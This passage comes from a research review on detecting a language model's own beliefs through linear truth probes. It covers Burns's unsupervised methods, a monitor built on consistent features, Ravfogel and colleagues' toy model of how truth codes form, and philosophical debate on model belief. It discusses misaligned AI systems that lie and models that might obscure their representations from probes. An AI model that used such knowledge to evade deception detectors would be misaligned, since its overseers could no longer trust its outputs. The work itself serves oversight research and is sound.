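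The third premise is only roughly true of people. A commenter on Burns's post proposed exploiting their inconsistency by testing whether a feature that classifies both "P" and "if P then Q" as true also classifies Q as true. The commenter expected a superhuman model's own beliefs to pass this test more often than its simulations of people, because the model would use less computation to make simulated views consistent. The test might exclude a careless imitation of an individual, but it is less likely to exclude a worldview that many people have worked to make consistent, such as a well-developed but false scientific theory.

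### Burns's proposals for finding the model's own view

Burns's plan also requires a model to represent truth separately from what people would say. He argued for this by imagining a prompt with several questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A sufficiently good predictor should continue with correct answers if it can produce them, so representing that the writer gives true answers would help it predict the text.

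A commenter asked whether training would favour truth over the worldview of the most accurate writers. Burns agreed that this worldview would probably be enough in many settings, but thought truth would improve prediction in some, including the prompt he had imagined. Ordinary training text can contain only a few such prompts, since people wrote most of it. Reports of how events turned out may be a better reason to expect a truth feature. A writer's opinions don't determine who won a match or what an instrument measured, so a model that tracked only opinions would predict these reports less well.

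Burns also worried that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences. MuZero, a program that plays board games, has superhuman concepts of this sort, and no probe for the truth of sentences could find them.

Burns planned to distinguish the model's view from a human's by how confident each was on questions beyond human knowledge. A commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, for instance when deceived. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. This answers the objection for ordinary human views, but not for Huben's candidates, because a simulated speaker with superhuman knowledge would also be confident on those questions. However, a model may not represent such speakers, since no such person has written anything for it to learn from.

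Burns sketched a different test for the feature that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Suppose researchers have found both this feature and the one that represents the model's own view, but do not know which is which. The two disagree exactly where the misaligned system would lie. Burns conjectured that a simulated liar must keep track of its lies. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the lying feature than from those behind the honest one. Researchers could measure this difference without labels.

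The conjecture is plausible for deliberate lies but doesn't extend to sincere mistakes. For example, someone who follows Bob's longitude rule for hemispheres doesn't need to keep track of which answers are wrong. The test also requires a way to separate the representations behind each feature, even though both features belong to the same model. Burns assumed throughout that the model does not actively try to obscure its representations.

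Another commenter proposed avoiding the choice between candidates by having a monitor treat an action as bad if any consistent and salient feature separated it from obviously good actions. If the model's own view were among those features, the monitor would catch every action that the model represents as bad. But it would also raise false alarms. If seven rival features each wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless actions, independently, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent, of harmless actions, and with hundreds of such rivals it would flag nearly all of them.

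### How a linear truth code can form

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model shows in detail how training can produce a truth feature. Each example makes two claims, assigning attribute y to subject x and attribute y′ to subject x′, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random.

The simplest version has one layer, which pays equal attention to every token so far. When the network comes to predict y′, its activation includes a contribution from x and another from y:

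- from x: −α₁ · [x] + β₁ · [the correct attribute of x]
- from y: α₂ · [the subject that y belongs to] − β₂ · [y]

Each pair of square brackets stands for a vector of length 1, vectors for different items are perpendicular, and the four coefficients are positive. If y is the correct attribute of x, then "the subject that y belongs to" is x itself, and the four terms reduce to

(α₂ − α₁) · [x] + (β₁ − β₂) · [y]

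so they largely cancel. If y is wrong, all four vectors are different and nothing cancels. The squared length of the sum is then greater by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

The leftover vector after a false statement depends on the statement's subject and attribute, so different false statements move the activation in different directions. A difference in length therefore does not by itself provide a direction that separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without layer normalisation, no linear probe can separate them at the token y.

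In this model, layer normalisation divides the activation by its length, which turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction. Suppose all four coefficients are 2. The leftover vector then has length 0 after a true statement and √(4 × 2²) = 4 after a false one. If the rest of the activation has length 3 and is perpendicular to the leftover vector, the whole activation has length 3 after a true statement and √(3² + 4²) = 5 after a false one. An entry that is always 1.5 before normalisation becomes 0.5 after a true statement and 0.3 after a false one, so a probe that reads this entry with a threshold of 0.4 classifies every statement correctly.

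After a false statement, the division also shrinks the scores for possible second attributes, which makes the network less confident in the attribute it has memorised.

The β₁ term, which retrieves each subject's correct attribute, forms first. The other three terms form later, which fits the delay between memorising the facts and encoding truth. In the version with trained attention and embeddings, truth becomes linearly readable at about the time the network starts to lower its confidence after false statements. A higher ρ delays this, but it still happens when only one example in a thousand is false.

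When every training example is true, the version with fixed attention still forms a truth code. The version that can also learn where to attend learns to ignore the first fact and forms no truth code. A truth code can therefore be a by-product of how a network stores facts, but a more flexible network may need some false text in training before it learns one.

Small transformers trained on natural-language sentences went through the same phases. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, and did not test whether a truth direction for one relation works for another, so their results do not address uniformity. They consider their mechanism a proof of concept and probably not the only way for truth to become linearly encoded.

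### Does the code represent belief or reliability?

In the toy model, the code resembles a belief in how it is formed, because it depends on whether a statement matches what the network has memorised. But the network uses it to estimate how reliable the rest of the text is. The training data cannot separate judging the statement from judging the text, since the two attributes in an example are always both correct or both random.

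Longer texts could separate them. Suppose that 95 per cent of the statements in reliable texts are true, that half of those in unreliable texts are, and that the two kinds of text are equally common. After nine true statements and one false one, the odds that the text is reliable are

(0.95/0.5)⁹ × (0.05/0.5) ≈ 32 to 1

A reliability feature should therefore still be high at the end of the false statement, while a belief feature should classify that statement as false.

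One of Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B fits the reliability interpretation somewhat better. They had the model complete a sentence that followed several false ones, and moved the activations at layer 11 from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones. This tended to make the correct completion more probable. We would expect that if the direction represents reliability, because the model would treat the text as more trustworthy. It is less obvious why making earlier false statements look true should help with a new one if the direction represents only whether each statement is true. But the researchers shifted the activations for the whole text, including the new sentence, so the result does not rule out a belief feature.

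The toy model also contains only one coherent view, because its false attributes are random. In a variation not in the paper, the false examples could come from a second author who always gives the same wrong attribute for each subject. The network would have to memorise both authors' attributes, and the first fact would reveal which author was writing. Using that information would remove all H(ρ) bits of uncertainty about the second attribute, the same reduction that tracking truth gives in the original model.

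If the two authors were equally common, swapping their names would leave the training data statistically unchanged, so nothing in the data could mark one author's attributes as true. Correct attributes stand out in the original model because they repeat and errors do not. The same difference could lead a real model to separate well-attested facts from scattered mistakes, but it would not help separate facts from a misconception that many people share.

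### Is there one set of beliefs to find?

Burns was optimistic about singling out a model's own view because he wanted to combine the consistency loss with enough other properties to identify truth uniquely. A commenter on his post argued that if truth is represented linearly, reading it directly is much simpler than calculating an answer that looks true to people, so both supervised and unsupervised methods have a good chance of finding it. The commenter gave better than even odds that this will hold, at least for some time after models pass human level.

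The best experimental support for Burns comes from probes that keep tracking the facts when a model speaks as someone else. The truth probe of Sturgeon and colleagues hardly changed its ratings when Llama adopted a historical persona, and probes on quirky models usually gave the right answer on Bob's prompts. These results suggest that models represent something more stable than the current speaker's opinion, but they don't show whether it is the model's own view or the view of a typical reliable author.

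Levinstein and Herrmann accept that models may well have beliefs but deny that researchers can find them by looking for consistency. They reject critics' argument that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences, since a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it largely an empirical question whether language models do the same.

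Levinstein and Herrmann object to relying on coherence because too many other structures satisfy it, as the count of coherent assignments showed. Farquhar and colleagues reach the same conclusion without taking a position on belief. They are concerned with whatever in a model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful. They add that labels would not fully solve the problem, because there is no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

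This position fits the proofs and the distractor experiments best, since it requires only that coherent rivals to truth exist and are sometimes more salient. It still allows beliefs to be found by other means, such as examining how the model uses a feature.

A language model may also have no single set of beliefs to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. The paper notes that this definition is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. A later review of Burns's post similarly guessed that language models contain no actual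 truth vector, but that a linear probe might still work in typical cases.

Herrmann and Levinstein allow for an intermediate case, in which a model might track truth using different representations for different subjects. The model would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Ying and colleagues found something somewhat like this: groups of datasets that share truth directions.

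This sceptical position may fit some models better than others. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying set of beliefs can predict a model's different outputs. It finds that highly capable models are coherent enough for this to work well, but early models may not be. Many experiments on truth directions used older or smaller models, so the lack of one stable view in their results may not carry over to newer models. However, the study covers only one-off decisions, and it acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models have beliefs.

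Philosophers have also challenged general arguments against attributing mental states to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, reject the claims that models cannot represent the world because they learn only to predict words, or because memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain their behaviour. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest attribution of mental states without claiming that models have rich mental lives or work internally as human minds do. If these arguments succeed, it is legitimate to talk about a model's beliefs, but those beliefs need not lie along one direction or be readable by a linear probe. In *Did you lie?*, the best detector for models with hidden beliefs used their written reasoning, not their activations. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

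Stability over time might help decide whether a feature represents a belief or a role. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require it, partly because there is no good way to measure it yet. People change their beliefs when they learn something new, but not usually when someone asks them to pretend. A belief feature should behave the same way. Researchers could test this by comparing how the feature responds to evidence against a claim with how it responds to a request to play someone who rejects the claim. The direction that reversed on "opposite day" would fail this test, because the conversation gave the model no evidence that any fact had changed.
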